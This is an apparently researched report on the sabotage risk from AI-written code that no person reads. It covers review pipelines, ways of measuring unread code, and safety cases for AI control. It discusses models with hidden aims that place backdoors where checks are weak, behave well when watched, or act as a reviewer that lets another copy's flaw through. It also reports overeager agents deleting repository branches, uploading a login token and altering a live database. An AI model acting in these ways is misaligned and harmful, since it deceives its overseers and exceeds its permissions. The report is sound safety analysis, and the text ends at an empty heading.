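# Code That No Human Has Read and the Risk of Undetected Sabotage by AI Systems

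## Unread code, and how sabotage differs from ordinary bugs

Unread code is software that an organisation has put into use without anyone reading it line by line. Programmers have always left some code unread, but in 2025 and 2026 companies began to hand programming to coding agents, AI models that write, run and change code over many steps with little human direction. Agents produce changes faster than people can read them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that the number of changes it accepted per day rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September (Anthropic, 2026).

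Most of the argument about unread code is about whether the code works and whether anyone can maintain it. Sabotage is a separate worry, meaning harm that an AI system causes on purpose, here through the code it writes or approves. One model may now write a program, write its tests and review the result. If that model had aims that nobody intended, the people who rely on the program would have few chances to find out, and the number would depend on the stages of the software's life at which a person still checks it.

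### From request to running software

A program begins as source code, which is text in a programming language that a trained person can read. Teams keep the current version in a shared store called a repository and update it one change at a time.

To add a feature or make a repair, an engineer used to read the surrounding code, decide what to change and type the new lines, so every change had at least one human reader, its author. With a coding agent, the engineer describes the task in plain language and the agent does the rest. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an extreme version of this at OpenAI. Starting in August 2025, a team that began with three engineers built an internal product of about a million lines in five months without typing any of the code themselves.

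The next check is testing. Tests are small programs that run the new code and compare the result with what it should be. Engineers who wrote their own tests had to think about how the code might fail, but agents now do much of the test writing too. *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) describes how the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has agents generate tests. Osmani favours tests that incorrect code can't easily pass. Some carry out a whole task as a user would. Others run the code on thousands of generated inputs to check a rule that must always hold, for instance that an account balance never falls below zero. When a team replaces an old system, it can run both versions on the same inputs and look for differences.

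The software company StrongDM adopted a rule that humans must neither write nor review the code for a product that manages user permissions. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, asks how anyone can prove that software works when agents write both the program and its tests. To address this problem, StrongDM hid its test scenarios from the coding agents.

The author then opens a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the shared code. Traditionally, a second person then read the new code, a step called code review. When Anthropic released an AI reviewer in March 2026, it already ran the tool on nearly every pull request but left approval to people, according to its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. By October, the Claude Code team no longer required a person to approve every change. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., 2026) describes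 a process in which some agents look for bugs, other agents vote on each finding, and a separate pass checks for security problems. A classifier, a program that sorts changes by risk, then determines whether a change needs approval from zero, one or two people. Changes to a few areas always need a person's approval. The developer paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, names billing, the program that installs updates and the files that control automated checks.

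After approval, someone merges the change, which means accepting it into the shared code. In Lopopolo's account, agents at OpenAI often merged their own pull requests, and human review was optional. Changes often need small repairs before the merge because of a failed check, a reviewer's comment or a conflict with another change. Osmani (2026), in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, recommends handing those repairs to an agent too.

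Next, the build uses a compiler (a translating program) and a set of scripts to turn source code into the form that a computer runs. People rarely read the output. They trust it because they trust the source code and the tools, and at OpenAI, agents wrote the release tools too.

Deployment is the release of finished software to users. The Claude Code team gives a change to Anthropic's own employees first and then releases it gradually, while the author and an on-call engineer watch for problems. At this stage, people monitor how the program behaves and no longer examine its code.

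The evidence from outside the AI companies is less clear. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. In it, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

### Bugs, vulnerabilities and backdoors

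A bug is a mistake that makes a program do something its author did not intend. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do something the system should forbid, such as reading another user's files. Most vulnerabilities are bugs. A backdoor is a hidden feature or weakness that lets someone who knows about it bypass a system's protections.

A vulnerability and a backdoor may differ only in the author's intention, which the code does not record. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, observed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) that people would have called a flaw he had planted a bug if it had not been deliberate. A reviewer can find and repair such a flaw without learning whether it was deliberate.

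Sabotage includes more than backdoors. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, published in February 2026 about its model Claude Opus 4.6, also considers tampering with experiments and with the training data of later models. Anthropic's definition also includes harm that a model causes inadvertently, if it raises the risk of a later catastrophe. The narrower sense, deliberate harm, is more useful for judging code because intent undermines the usual way of measuring how well checks work.

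Teams learn how good their checks are mostly from ordinary bugs. They take a set of known flaws, count how many a reviewer finds, and call that share the detection rate. This rate is an average weighted by where bugs happen to fall. If a share *p* of all bugs falls in a given part of the program, and the checks catch a flaw there with probability *d*, the measured rate is the sum of *p* × *d* over all the parts. In an invented example, a program has ten equal parts, and the checks catch 95% of flaws in nine of them and 15% in the tenth. If bugs are scattered evenly, the team measures a detection rate of 87%. But an author who wants a flaw to survive, and who knows which part is weak, can put it there, where the same checks catch 15% of flaws.

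Accidental flaws also tend to get noticed, because they crash the program or produce wrong answers in testing or use. A backdoor can leave every ordinary function working, so tests of those functions may still pass. The most encouraging published figures are therefore limited evidence about sabotage. Between June and September 2026, the number of merged pull requests in Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team later had to undo fell by more than 40%. Wang and colleagues treat that share, together with the rate of incidents, as the guardrail on reducing human review. These measures are good evidence about mistakes that somebody notices, but a flaw that does nothing until someone uses it would not raise either one.

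Several checks in a row help less than they seem to. If three checks each miss one flaw in ten, and their misses are independent, only one flaw in a thousand gets past all three. But paddo notes that every reviewer in the Claude Code process is Claude, and reports that models repeated their own failures in private benchmarks. For example, Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one change in all four runs. A shared blind spot lets some ordinary bugs through, but the problem is worse with sabotage, because the model judging the flaw could have the same aims as the model that wrote it.

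A saboteur does not necessarily get the worst-case rate, because it has to know where the checks are weak, and a clumsy attempt may stand out more than an honest mistake would. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 would struggle both to find high-impact openings where nobody was likely to catch it and to exploit them fully. That judgement applies to one model, and Anthropic has since released stronger ones.

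### Three sources of harm

A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer or user did not intend. It might consistently hold a goal that it conceals and acts on in many situations, or it might adopt a harmful goal only in narrow circumstances. Anthropic considers its evidence against a consistent hidden goal in Opus 4.6 stronger than its evidence against harmful goals that arise only occasionally, because those might arise in situations that nobody thought to test.

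Someone who can reach the training process, or slip material into the training data, might also teach a model to misbehave when it suits them, so that the model carries out a human plan. Anthropic concedes that such tampering could substantially change a model's behaviour even if the company's own methods stayed the same, and that it cannot definitively rule this out. Its report also does not cover threats in which deliberate harm by humans plays a central part, so its assessment of "very low but not negligible" risk does not apply to every route to a backdoor.

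An AI agent can be reckless without any hostile aim. Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which its agents misbehaved. The examples it has published include agents deleting branches of a repository after misinterpreting an instruction, uploading an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and attempting to alter a live database. Anthropic calls the models in these cases overeager because they took initiative in ways the user had not intended. It described the incidents when it introduced a setting for Claude Code in which AI classifiers approve the agent's actions in place of the user.

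By the definition above, reckless damage is not sabotage, though it can be just as harmful. The distinction matters because each source of damage calls for different evidence. An overeager agent has no reason to hide anything, so its accidents appear in logs and a developer can count them. A model with a hidden aim might behave well whenever it expected scrutiny, so a clean log is much weaker evidence against misalignment than against recklessness. Assessing the risk of tampering mainly requires establishing who had access to the model and its training data, which is a matter of the developer's security.

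### Software that nobody fully read

Defenders of unread code can fairly reply that reading code never gave certainty either. *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026) responds to Robert C. Martin, author of the programming book *Clean Code*, who said in July 2026 that he did not read any of the code his agents wrote and relied on extensive tests instead. Seemann first wondered how anyone could then know that the code was correct, but then reflected that inspection had always missed some bugs, though some research ranks it among the better ways of finding them. In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) no longer advises programmers to review every generated line, but insists that each change still needs some review and a person who is responsible for the decision to ship it.

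Seemann's examples are honest mistakes. Deliberate flaws predate AI programming, and in two well-known cases reading the source code would not have been enough to find the flaw.

Thompson gave the first of these in his 1983 Turing Award lecture, published in August 1984. He showed that a compiler could put a backdoor into a program while the source code of both the program and the compiler looked clean. He concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself," and added that no amount of scrutiny of the source would change this. He used a compiler only as an example, and any program that handles other programs would have served.

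The online notes *Trusting Trust* cite forum posts saying that Thompson actually did this inside his own organisation, and that a colleague noticed only because the compiler grew slightly each time it compiled itself.

Thompson's conclusion is too strong to follow in practice, since nobody writes all their own software. Later work also softened it. A reader's note in an annotated edition of his *Reflections on Trusting Trust* refers to a countermeasure from the note writer's doctoral dissertation. Source code alone still cannot establish trust, however, and Thompson suggested that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the software. Coffee (2004), in *Reflections on Thompsons Reflections*, argued instead that organisations should treat important systems as untrustworthy and place independent limits on what those systems can do. When an AI model writes the software, following Thompson's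 advice requires evidence about the model, while Coffee's approach can work without that evidence if the limits are independent of the model.

The second case involved a human contributor to XZ Utils, a set of free file-compression tools included in many versions of the Linux operating system. On 29 March 2024 the engineer Andres Freund told a public security mailing list that recent releases contained a backdoor. He found it after noticing odd symptoms on his machines for some weeks, including remote logins that used too much processing power. He had not been reviewing the project's code. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) showed that a login attempt that normally took 0.3 seconds now took 0.8.

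Freund first assumed that someone had compromised one distributor's copy, then traced the fault to the project itself. He wrote that the contributor who made the changes was either directly involved or the victim of a serious break-in. He thought a break-in was less likely because the contributor had been discussing supposed fixes on several mailing lists.

Reading the public source code of XZ Utils would not have been enough to find its backdoor. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) explained that the repository showed nothing amiss because the packages users downloaded did not match it. The first bad release dated from late February, so the backdoor lasted about a month. According to Freund, most Linux distributions had not yet adopted the affected versions, or had done so only in pre-release form.

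The quick discovery of the XZ backdoor is not very reassuring, because people found it only after it slowed logins, and nobody knows how many other backdoors cause no slowdown. Finding it also took someone who knew how long a login should take and was curious enough to investigate a half-second delay. That kind of familiarity may be getting rarer. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic said in describing its review process that nobody on the team keeps a complete mental model of the codebase.

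## Finding out how much code no person has read

Companies that publish statistics on AI programming mostly report how much code AI models write, but judging the risk of sabotage requires knowing what share of running code no person has read. None of the figures below measures that share directly, though some put limits on it.

### Written, approved, read and understood

People often treat four quantities as one. Code is *written by AI* if a model produced the text. A person has *approved* it if they gave the permission the team requires before a merge, which may take one click. They have *read* it if they went through it line by line. They have *understood* it if they could explain what it does and predict how it would behave on untried inputs.

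People must read code to understand it, but reading it does not guarantee that they will. Approval is also an unreliable sign of whether a person has read a change. A busy engineer can approve a change without reading it, and an engineer can study a change that only an AI reviewer approved.

The figure that companies publish most often is the share of their code written by AI. This gives a rough upper limit on the share that no person has read, because engineers read code as they type it. If AI wrote 80% of a company's new lines and people typed the rest, the unread share could be anywhere from zero, if people read everything the AI wrote, to 80%.

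The share of code that nobody has read also depends on whether you count changes or lines. Suppose a team merges 90 changes of 10 lines each without reading them, and 10 changes of 500 lines each after careful reading. Then 90% of the changes are unread, but they contain only 900 of the 5,900 new lines, or about 15%. The unread share of new code can also differ from the unread share of all the code in use, much of which may be years old.

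### What the AI companies count

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company counts the lines it can attribute to Claude among those merged into production (software in actual use). It calls the figure conservative, partly because its attribution records have gaps and automatic tools generated some of the remaining lines. Nobody typed those lines either, so the share of Anthropic's code that no person has read could in principle be higher than Claude's share.

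Such a figure can change a lot depending on what counts as code. Anthropic's leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more by including scripts and experimental code. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research had earlier disputed a 90% claim by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Its *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that the average for merged lines was more like 50%, but that the share would be closer to 90% if it included everything useful, even scripts run only once. A figure for production code leaves out those scripts, which matter for sabotage because tampering with experiments is one of the harms that Anthropic's risk report covers.

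Anthropic also reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The report's introduction gives the comparison period as 2021 to 2025, while Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, gives it as 2021 to 2024. Output per engineer stayed flat until the end of 2024 and then began to climb, so the baseline is the same for 2024 as for 2021 to 2024. Anthropic says these engineers direct and review Claude's work, but it doesn't say how much of the code they read.

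Google's announcement in April 2026 changed meaning as other outlets repeated it. Kanchwala (2026), in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*, quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that AI generates 75% of new code and engineers approve it. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* says that human developers "reviewed" the code, which suggests that they read it, but Pichai said only that engineers approve it. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) gives the earlier figures as 25% in 2024 and 50% in autumn 2025. According to Particle News (2026), Google has not explained whether it counts lines, accepted suggestions or merged changes.

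Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, tried to measure how much people still contribute. The company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded in October that AI is automating some parts of AI research "but humans remain involved". According to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, AI was completing 91.3% of the code changes inside DeepMind by September. Only 11.9% of pull requests were fully autonomous, defined as fewer than three exchanges between a person and the AI about the work. The claim that about 88% of changes still need a human to steer or contribute is based on the remaining 88.1%.

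DeepMind's measure counts conversation with the agent, which doesn't show whether anyone read the code. The 88% can include a change made by an engineer who sent ten messages about how the program behaves without ever opening the code, while the 12% can include one made by an engineer who sent a single message and then read every line of the result. The figure is fair evidence that people still pay attention to most of the tasks they hand over, but it leaves almost as much uncertainty as before about how much code goes unread.

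OpenAI's figures are less precise. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told a conference that AI was writing about 80% of the company's code. He may have been speaking of programmers in general, and the 80% sounds like an estimate, since he added that it was hard to know what percentage AI was not writing. Fortune (2026) quoted an OpenAI researcher known online as roon, who had stopped writing code altogether.

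Other large companies count different things. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* reports that in April 2025 Microsoft's chief executive gave a range of 20% to 30% for some projects. Meta instead set a target for agents to assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups. An agent can assist with a change that an engineer mostly typed, so Meta's target isn't comparable to Google's 75%.

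At the start of 2026, AI wrote a much smaller share of the code at most organisations than at the AI companies. DX, which sells tools for measuring programmers' productivity, found that AI had generated 27.4% of merged code across more than 500 organisations, up from 22%. daily.dev, which summarised the data, attributes the modest rise more to teams being slow to change how they work than to limits of the models. If people typed most of the rest, less than a third of the new code written in-house at a typical organisation was unread.

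### Teams that have given up human review

A few teams have said openly that they do not depend on people reading the code. For these teams, the upper limit on the share of unread code is close to 100%, and the main uncertainty is whether anyone reads some of it anyway.

Lopopolo's team at OpenAI merged about 1,500 pull requests in five months, an average of 3.5 per engineer per day. An agent reviewed its own changes, asked other agents to review them, and repeated this until they all approved. Lopopolo describes human review as optional, but *Zero Human-Written Code*, a summary by the software vendor ZenML, reports a rule against human code reviews. People probably looked briefly at some changes, because Lopopolo mentions small clean-up changes that mostly take less than a minute to review. The product was still an internal test version, though hundreds of people inside OpenAI had used it.

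StrongDM bans human review, which leaves less doubt about whether a person has read its code. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) says that his team instead has agents run the software through scenarios that represent a user's whole task. The team then estimates what fraction of those runs would satisfy the user, and calls this fraction "satisfaction". It turned to scenarios after agents took shortcuts to pass narrowly written tests. A high satisfaction score, like a passed test, is weak evidence that the software contains no backdoor.

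The StrongDM team had only three people when Willison visited in October 2025, and he said security software was the last thing he would have expected anyone to build from unreviewed code. The approach is called the "dark factory", after factories where robots work with the lights off, and it is the top level in the writer Dan Shapiro's five-level scale of AI programming. *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026), a Stanford Law School commentary on StrongDM, objects that the approach inverts how people assign responsibility for software and that existing regulation is not ready for it.

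Outsiders may read code that its makers never read. StrongDM published one of its programs, a store for AI conversation histories, with about 32,000 lines of source code that anyone can inspect. It released another, a coding agent called Attractor, as three detailed specification documents with no code. Users give the documents to a coding agent of their choice, which writes the program. Each user could therefore get different code, and a person who carefully read one version would learn little about the others.

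### Merge rates and surveys

Outside these teams, public records of agents' work show which changes people accepted. The website Amplifying counted pull requests on public projects from the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Between 31 August and 25 October 2026, projects merged 1,839,235 of 2,142,760 pull requests (85.8%), or about 230,000 a week. Amplifying treats the count as an estimate because it infers which pull requests came from Codex. The count also misses most work that programmers do with Codex on their own computers.

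A high merge rate might mean that the code was good, that people merged it without checking it, or that they tried it out and merged it because it worked. A project could merge 86% of the pull requests it receives whether its maintainers read all of the code or none of it. To count pull requests that nobody reviewed, a researcher would at least have to check each one for a human approval or comment, which would show that someone responded but not that they read the code.

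Surveys could ask people directly whether they read the code, but the questions have to be precise. In the CodeRabbit-sponsored survey, for example, organisations that rely on agents to review the agents' own code may also have people read it. An engineer might honestly say "I review all my code" after reading a summary and trying out the program. A useful survey would ask whether respondents had read every changed line in the last pull request they approved, and whether they could explain the changes without help.

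### How long it would take to read everything

Reading takes time, which limits how much code people can have read. A hypothetical engineer who merged 500 lines a week in 2024 would merge 4,000 a week after Anthropic's eightfold increase. The table gives the hours one careful reader would need each week at three assumed reading speeds.

| Assumed reading speed | Hours for 500 lines | Hours for 4,000 lines |
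|---|---|---|
| 100 lines an hour | 5 | 40 |
| 200 lines an hour | 2.5 | 20 |
| 400 lines an hour | 1.25 | 10 |

If every engineer's code needs one reader and the engineers share the reading equally, these are also the hours each engineer must spend reading. At 200 lines an hour, reading takes 20 hours, half of a 40-hour week. Engineers who kept to their old 2.5 hours would leave 87.5% of the code unread.

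At any reading speed, reading eight times as much code takes eight times as long. If each member of a team spent more than five hours a week on careful review in 2024, each would need more than 40 hours a week to review eight times the output, which is more than a full working week. Anthropic makes the same point with Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. It reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at the company. *AI agents are great at writing new code* (Hale, 2026) describes the same bottleneck across the industry.

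Anthropic warns that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. In its March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated a fourfold increase in output. But someone reviewing the code line by line has to read every line, useful or not. Kwa, who used the eightfold figure to estimate how much more research gets done, had to assume that the new lines match older code in quality and verbosity. The reading estimate requires only the assumption that a line takes about as long to read as it used to. That assumption could be wrong in either direction, since repetitive code is quick to read and unfamiliar code is slow.

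Twenty hours of reading a week is a lot, but a company that wanted a person to read every line could still manage it, because engineers who no longer type code have more time to read. However, the number of changes that Anthropic accepted per day rose about twelvefold between May and September 2026. Unless the changes became much shorter or the company hired very quickly, 20 hours of reading in the spring would have become far more than a working week by the autumn.

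Lopopolo's project allows a similar check with real output. At 400 lines an hour, reading a million lines once takes 2,500 hours. Working 40 hours a week for 22 weeks, the original three engineers would have had 2,640 hours between them, so they could hardly have read it all and done any other work. The team later grew to seven, which gave it more time, but it also had more than a million lines to read, because agents rewrote some of the code along the way and the million counts only what remained at the end.

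### Estimating the unread share from a team's records

An organisation can use the same arithmetic to calculate a minimum for its own unread share. Let *L* be the number of lines it merged in a period, *h* the total hours people spent viewing proposed changes, and *s* the fastest speed at which anyone could plausibly read with care. People read at most *s* × *h* lines, so the unread share is at least 1 − (*s* × *h*) / *L*. Suppose a department merges 100,000 lines in a week and its review software records 100 hours of viewing. At 400 lines an hour, people read at most 40,000 lines, so at least 60% went unread. The true share is probably higher, because people don't always read the changes they have open. It could be lower if engineers also read code in programs that keep no such record.

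Outsiders can do part of this measurement for public projects. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed 7,524 pull requests that OpenAI merged into the public Codex repository between April 2025 and June 2026, using the text of each change and the authors and dates of its component edits. Such records show the length of each change and roughly how much time was available, but not how much was spent reading. A count of pull requests can also be informative. Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny wrote on X that he had shipped 22 pull requests one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude, according to Fortune. In an eight-hour day, 27 pull requests leave just under 18 minutes each for giving instructions, testing and reading. That is plenty for a small repair but far too little for a long change, though colleagues may also have read the changes.

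Logs can't show how well people understood the code they approved. A manager could check by picking merged changes at random and asking the people who approved them to explain what the code does. Anthropic's evidence on this is informal. Many of its staff think Claude's code is now about as good as human code. Their standard includes whether another engineer could understand the code and build on it, but meeting that standard doesn't establish that anyone has tried to understand it. One employee told the company that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

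## What a safety case has to show when people no longer read the code

An organisation that knows how much of its code goes unread still has to decide whether to rely on that code. Nuclear engineers face similar decisions and justify them with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain formally introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965 and that the method has since spread to cars, health care and high-rise buildings.

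Older safety rules mostly told engineers which practices to follow. After an accident, investigators worked out what had gone wrong and wrote a rule to prevent a repeat. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, considers this approach effective for things like building codes but points out that it does nothing to anticipate new ways of failing. Coding agents are so new that there are few past accidents to learn from.

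### Claims, evidence and assumptions

A safety case starts from a top claim, which is exactly what the team wants to establish. For a company that sells payment software, the top claim might be that the next release contains no deliberate flaw that lets someone take customers' money. The team divides this into sub-claims that are easier to support: the source code contains no such flaw, the build did not add one, and customers receive the program the team built. The team then lists the evidence for each sub-claim, such as test results or review records.

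The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) summarizes a safety case as a precise claim about what "safe" means, some evidence, and an argument that links the two. The argument is easy to leave out. Suppose a team claims that its program has no backdoor, and its evidence is that the program passed every test. The team would have to argue that any backdoor would make at least one test fail, which is plainly false once written down. Feakins and colleagues found a similar gap in an outline of an AI safety case, which supported a claim of "no risk of novel Cyberattack" with evidence but no argument.

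Every case also depends on assumptions, which are statements it relies on without arguing for them. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the US aviation regulator, gives the example of a claim that engineers have eliminated all the hazards they identified. Eliminating those hazards makes a system safe only if the engineers identified every credible hazard. The payment company's case assumes that a flaw can enter only through the source code, the build or the delivery to customers. If a coding agent can also alter the running system directly, the assumption is false, and the case fails even if all its evidence is sound.

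Rushby calls the reasoning in a safety case inductive, meaning that each step strongly supports its claim without proving it. He also treats confirmation bias as one of the main obstacles to judging cases well, because the people judging a case tend to find what they hope to find. Holloway and Graydon drop the words "compelling, comprehensible and valid" from a common definition of the safety case, because a safety case can lack all three qualities. When a company publishes a safety case, readers therefore still have to check it.

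### How AI researchers adopted the method

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to catastrophes caused by AI. A developer argues that the probability of a catastrophe during a set period is below a threshold such as 0.1%. The developer first describes the whole system, including the models, the ordinary software and the people who work with them. It then lists the outcomes it has to prevent, justifies its assumptions about the setting, and divides the system into parts. Finally, it assesses what each part could do alone and what the parts could do together. This last step matters a great deal for code. A developer might show that its coding agent could not get a backdoor past an honest reviewer, and that its reviewer could not plant one, yet overlook that the reviewer might deliberately let the agent's backdoor through.

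Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four types:

- *Inability*: the model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting.
- *Control*: the model could not cause the harm given the safeguards around it.
- *Trustworthiness*: the model could cause the harm but reliably behaves as intended.
- *Deference*: credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe.

They expect developers to move down this list as models become more powerful. AISI made a similar point in its early plans for research on safety cases. It said capability tests were enough for existing models, which lacked the capabilities for the most severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, but stronger models would need other arguments. A simple inability argument no longer works for sabotage through code, because a model that can write most of a company's software can also write a harmful line. The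 developer has to argue that the model could not get that line past the checks, or that it would not try.

A control argument addresses a problem that average detection rates leave open, which is that a model may choose flaws the checks are likely to miss. Clymer and colleagues ask developers to assume that the model follows the best strategy available to it, so developers have to test the checks with flaws chosen by a determined opponent. A red team plays that opponent, and the developer must show that the team is about as good as the model at finding ways past the checks, which gets harder to show as models improve.

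When a team accepts an AI reviewer's approval without any further check, it is relying on deference, perhaps without realising it. Clymer and colleagues would accept an AI adviser's judgement only after a separate argument that the adviser is trustworthy. If the reviewer is a copy of the model that wrote the code, the reasoning is circular. The team reviews the code because it doesn't know whether the model is trustworthy, but it can rely on the review only if the model is trustworthy.

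### What critics have added since 2024

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argued that safety cases could serve both government regulation and companies' own safety policies. AISI then published a template for an inability argument, which it called a proof of concept. It said a full case would also have to argue that the organisation has a suitable safety culture and that its staff have the right knowledge. The claim about staff knowledge is one of the hardest to support when no one has read the code.

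Feakins and colleagues object that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method. Engineers traditionally maintain a safety case from the start of development until they retire the system. Most AI safety cases cover only whether the system is safe to release, and rely largely on the developer having tested it and found no problem. Feakins and colleagues write that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They warn of "paper safety", in which the case becomes a formality. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) similarly describes the safety case as a shared understanding of how to manage safety, not just a document.

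The critics also disagree about remedies. Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. This seems a sensible guard against confirmation bias, but Feakins and colleagues report that the British defence ministry considered risk cases and rejected them. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts the whole safety case approach and thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a safety case properly is a way of collecting evidence.

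Their complaint about timing applies especially to unread code. At a company that merges changes as fast as Anthropic does, an argument about one version of the program is out of date within hours, and the company may replace the model behind its agents within months. The top claim therefore has to be about the process that produces, checks and releases changes. Someone must also reopen the case whenever the model, the reviewer or the agents' permissions change.

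A more modest claim might be easier to support. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes "marginal" claims, which hold that a system is at least as safe as an earlier version or some other comparator. A company could claim that its AI-reviewed code is at least as safe as the code its people used to review. It could compare the number of incidents caused by ordinary bugs before and after the switch. But it has no baseline for sabotage, because nobody knows how many undetected flaws human programmers planted. A single model may also write most of a large company's code, whereas a dishonest employee can tamper with only a small part of it.

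### The traditional argument for software

Few companies write a safety case for ordinary software, but the way they used to work implied one: an accountable person wrote the code, another person read it, and the tests passed. The table lists the claims in this argument, each of which a safety case for unread code has to replace.

| Traditional claim | Why it fails when AI does the work | What has to replace it |
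|---|---|---|
| An accountable person wrote the code | A model wrote it, and a model has no job or freedom to lose | Evidence about how the model behaves, or safeguards that would hold even if it were hostile |
| Another person read and understood the code | An AI reviewer read it, perhaps with the author's blind spots or aims | A detection rate for deliberate flaws, and evidence that reviewer and author do not fail together |
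| The tests check what users need | The agent that wrote the program also chose the tests | Requirements and tests that the agent did not write and cannot change |
| The program does nothing that nobody asked for | No person has compared the code with the request | An independent check for unrequested functions, or limits on what the program can do |
| The running program matches the source code | Agents may also write the build and release tools | Build tools that the agents cannot alter |

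Much of the confidence in a human programmer comes from facts outside the code. An employer interviews its programmers and knows where they live, and a programmer who plants a backdoor risks dismissal and prosecution. A company can still make an engineer responsible for each change an agent produces, as Osmani recommends. That gives the engineer a reason to be careful, but their honesty is not evidence about code they haven't read.

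When people stop reading the code, the claim that it contains no unrequested functions loses the most support. Rushby, reconstructing the logic of an aviation standard, separates whether software requirements include everything the whole aircraft system needs from whether they include anything extra. The same distinction applies to code. Tests are good at showing that a requested function is missing, because the tester knows what to look for. They are much worse at revealing an extra function, such as a backdoor, because the tester would have to think of it first.

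### Independence in aviation

DO-178C, the international standard for aircraft software, is aviation's model case for separating author and checker. Engineers assign each piece of software a level, from A to E, according to the worst effect its misbehaviour could have on the aircraft, and must then meet a list of objectives for that level. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* lists 71 objectives at Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic. Of these, 33 require independence, which means that the people who verify an item must not be the people who developed it. At Level D, where a failure would be minor, 5 of the 26 objectives require independence. At Level B, according to Holloway and Graydon, the objectives that require independence include showing that the source code complies with its detailed requirements.

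Other fields have similar rules. NASA, for example, has required a separate team to verify the software for its top category of projects and some others. The first reason it gives is that large systems are too big and complex for any one of its developers to understand.

DO-178C also covers a situation close to AI review, in which a tool does the checking and nobody verifies its results. Engineers who use such results to meet an objective must first qualify the tool under a companion standard, DO-330, according to Rapita Systems' *SOI #3*. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Independence Meaning for DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-0 Objective 5* (2024), an informational paper without official force, says that at DO-330's two most demanding levels, a tool's developers should not write its acceptance tests. By analogy, a company that lets an AI reviewer approve code on its own would need tests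 of that reviewer written by someone other than the reviewer's developer.

The standard helps less against sabotage than these rules suggest. It concerns correctness, meaning that the software does what its requirements state. Holloway and Graydon show that correctness leads to safety only because a separate process is supposed to put everything needed for safety into the requirements. The standard also rarely gives reasons for its objectives. When the committee tried to write the reasons down, its members agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary but often disagreed about why. That makes it hard to judge whether a new kind of checker would serve the same purpose as a human one.

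Aviation software has a very good safety record. As of 2015, Rushby knew of no serious aircraft incident that investigators had traced to faulty software, although they had traced some to faulty requirements. But *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, by Graydon and Holloway, cautions that researchers know little about whether standards for safety-critical software work, or even what "working" would mean. Aviation's record also mostly reflects honest mistakes by people, so it is weak evidence about flaws that models introduce deliberately.

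### Whether two models count as independent

The rule that a checker must not have developed the item, if read literally, might allow a second copy of the same model to check the code. The copy does not remember writing the code, and with different instructions it can find slips that the first copy missed. But the rule is about people, and separate people also have different knowledge and motives. A programmer who wants a colleague to approve a backdoor has to ask, and the colleague may report it.

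Two copies of one model have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, so they would share any hidden aim. If one copy reviews the other's code, it can recognise a flaw that serves that aim and let it pass, even if the two never agreed on a plan. A safety case should therefore treat review by a second copy as some protection against mistakes but almost none against a shared aim.

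Two different models from one developer are more independent than two copies of the same model, but the developer may well have trained them on similar data with similar methods, so they could share both blind spots and aims. An insider who tampered with one model's training might also be able to tamper with the other's. Developers sometimes choose an older or less capable model as the checker because they have better grounds to trust it. This argument depends on evidence that the checker is honest, not on its independence, and it is weaker if the other model is much better at writing code than the checker is at reading it.

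Two developers have separate staff and security, so one insider is unlikely to control models from both. The models may still make similar mistakes, since developers train on much of the same public text and code. A human reviewer differs from the model that wrote the code in all these respects, but people also overlook some kinds of problems.

### Two reviewers and a million changes

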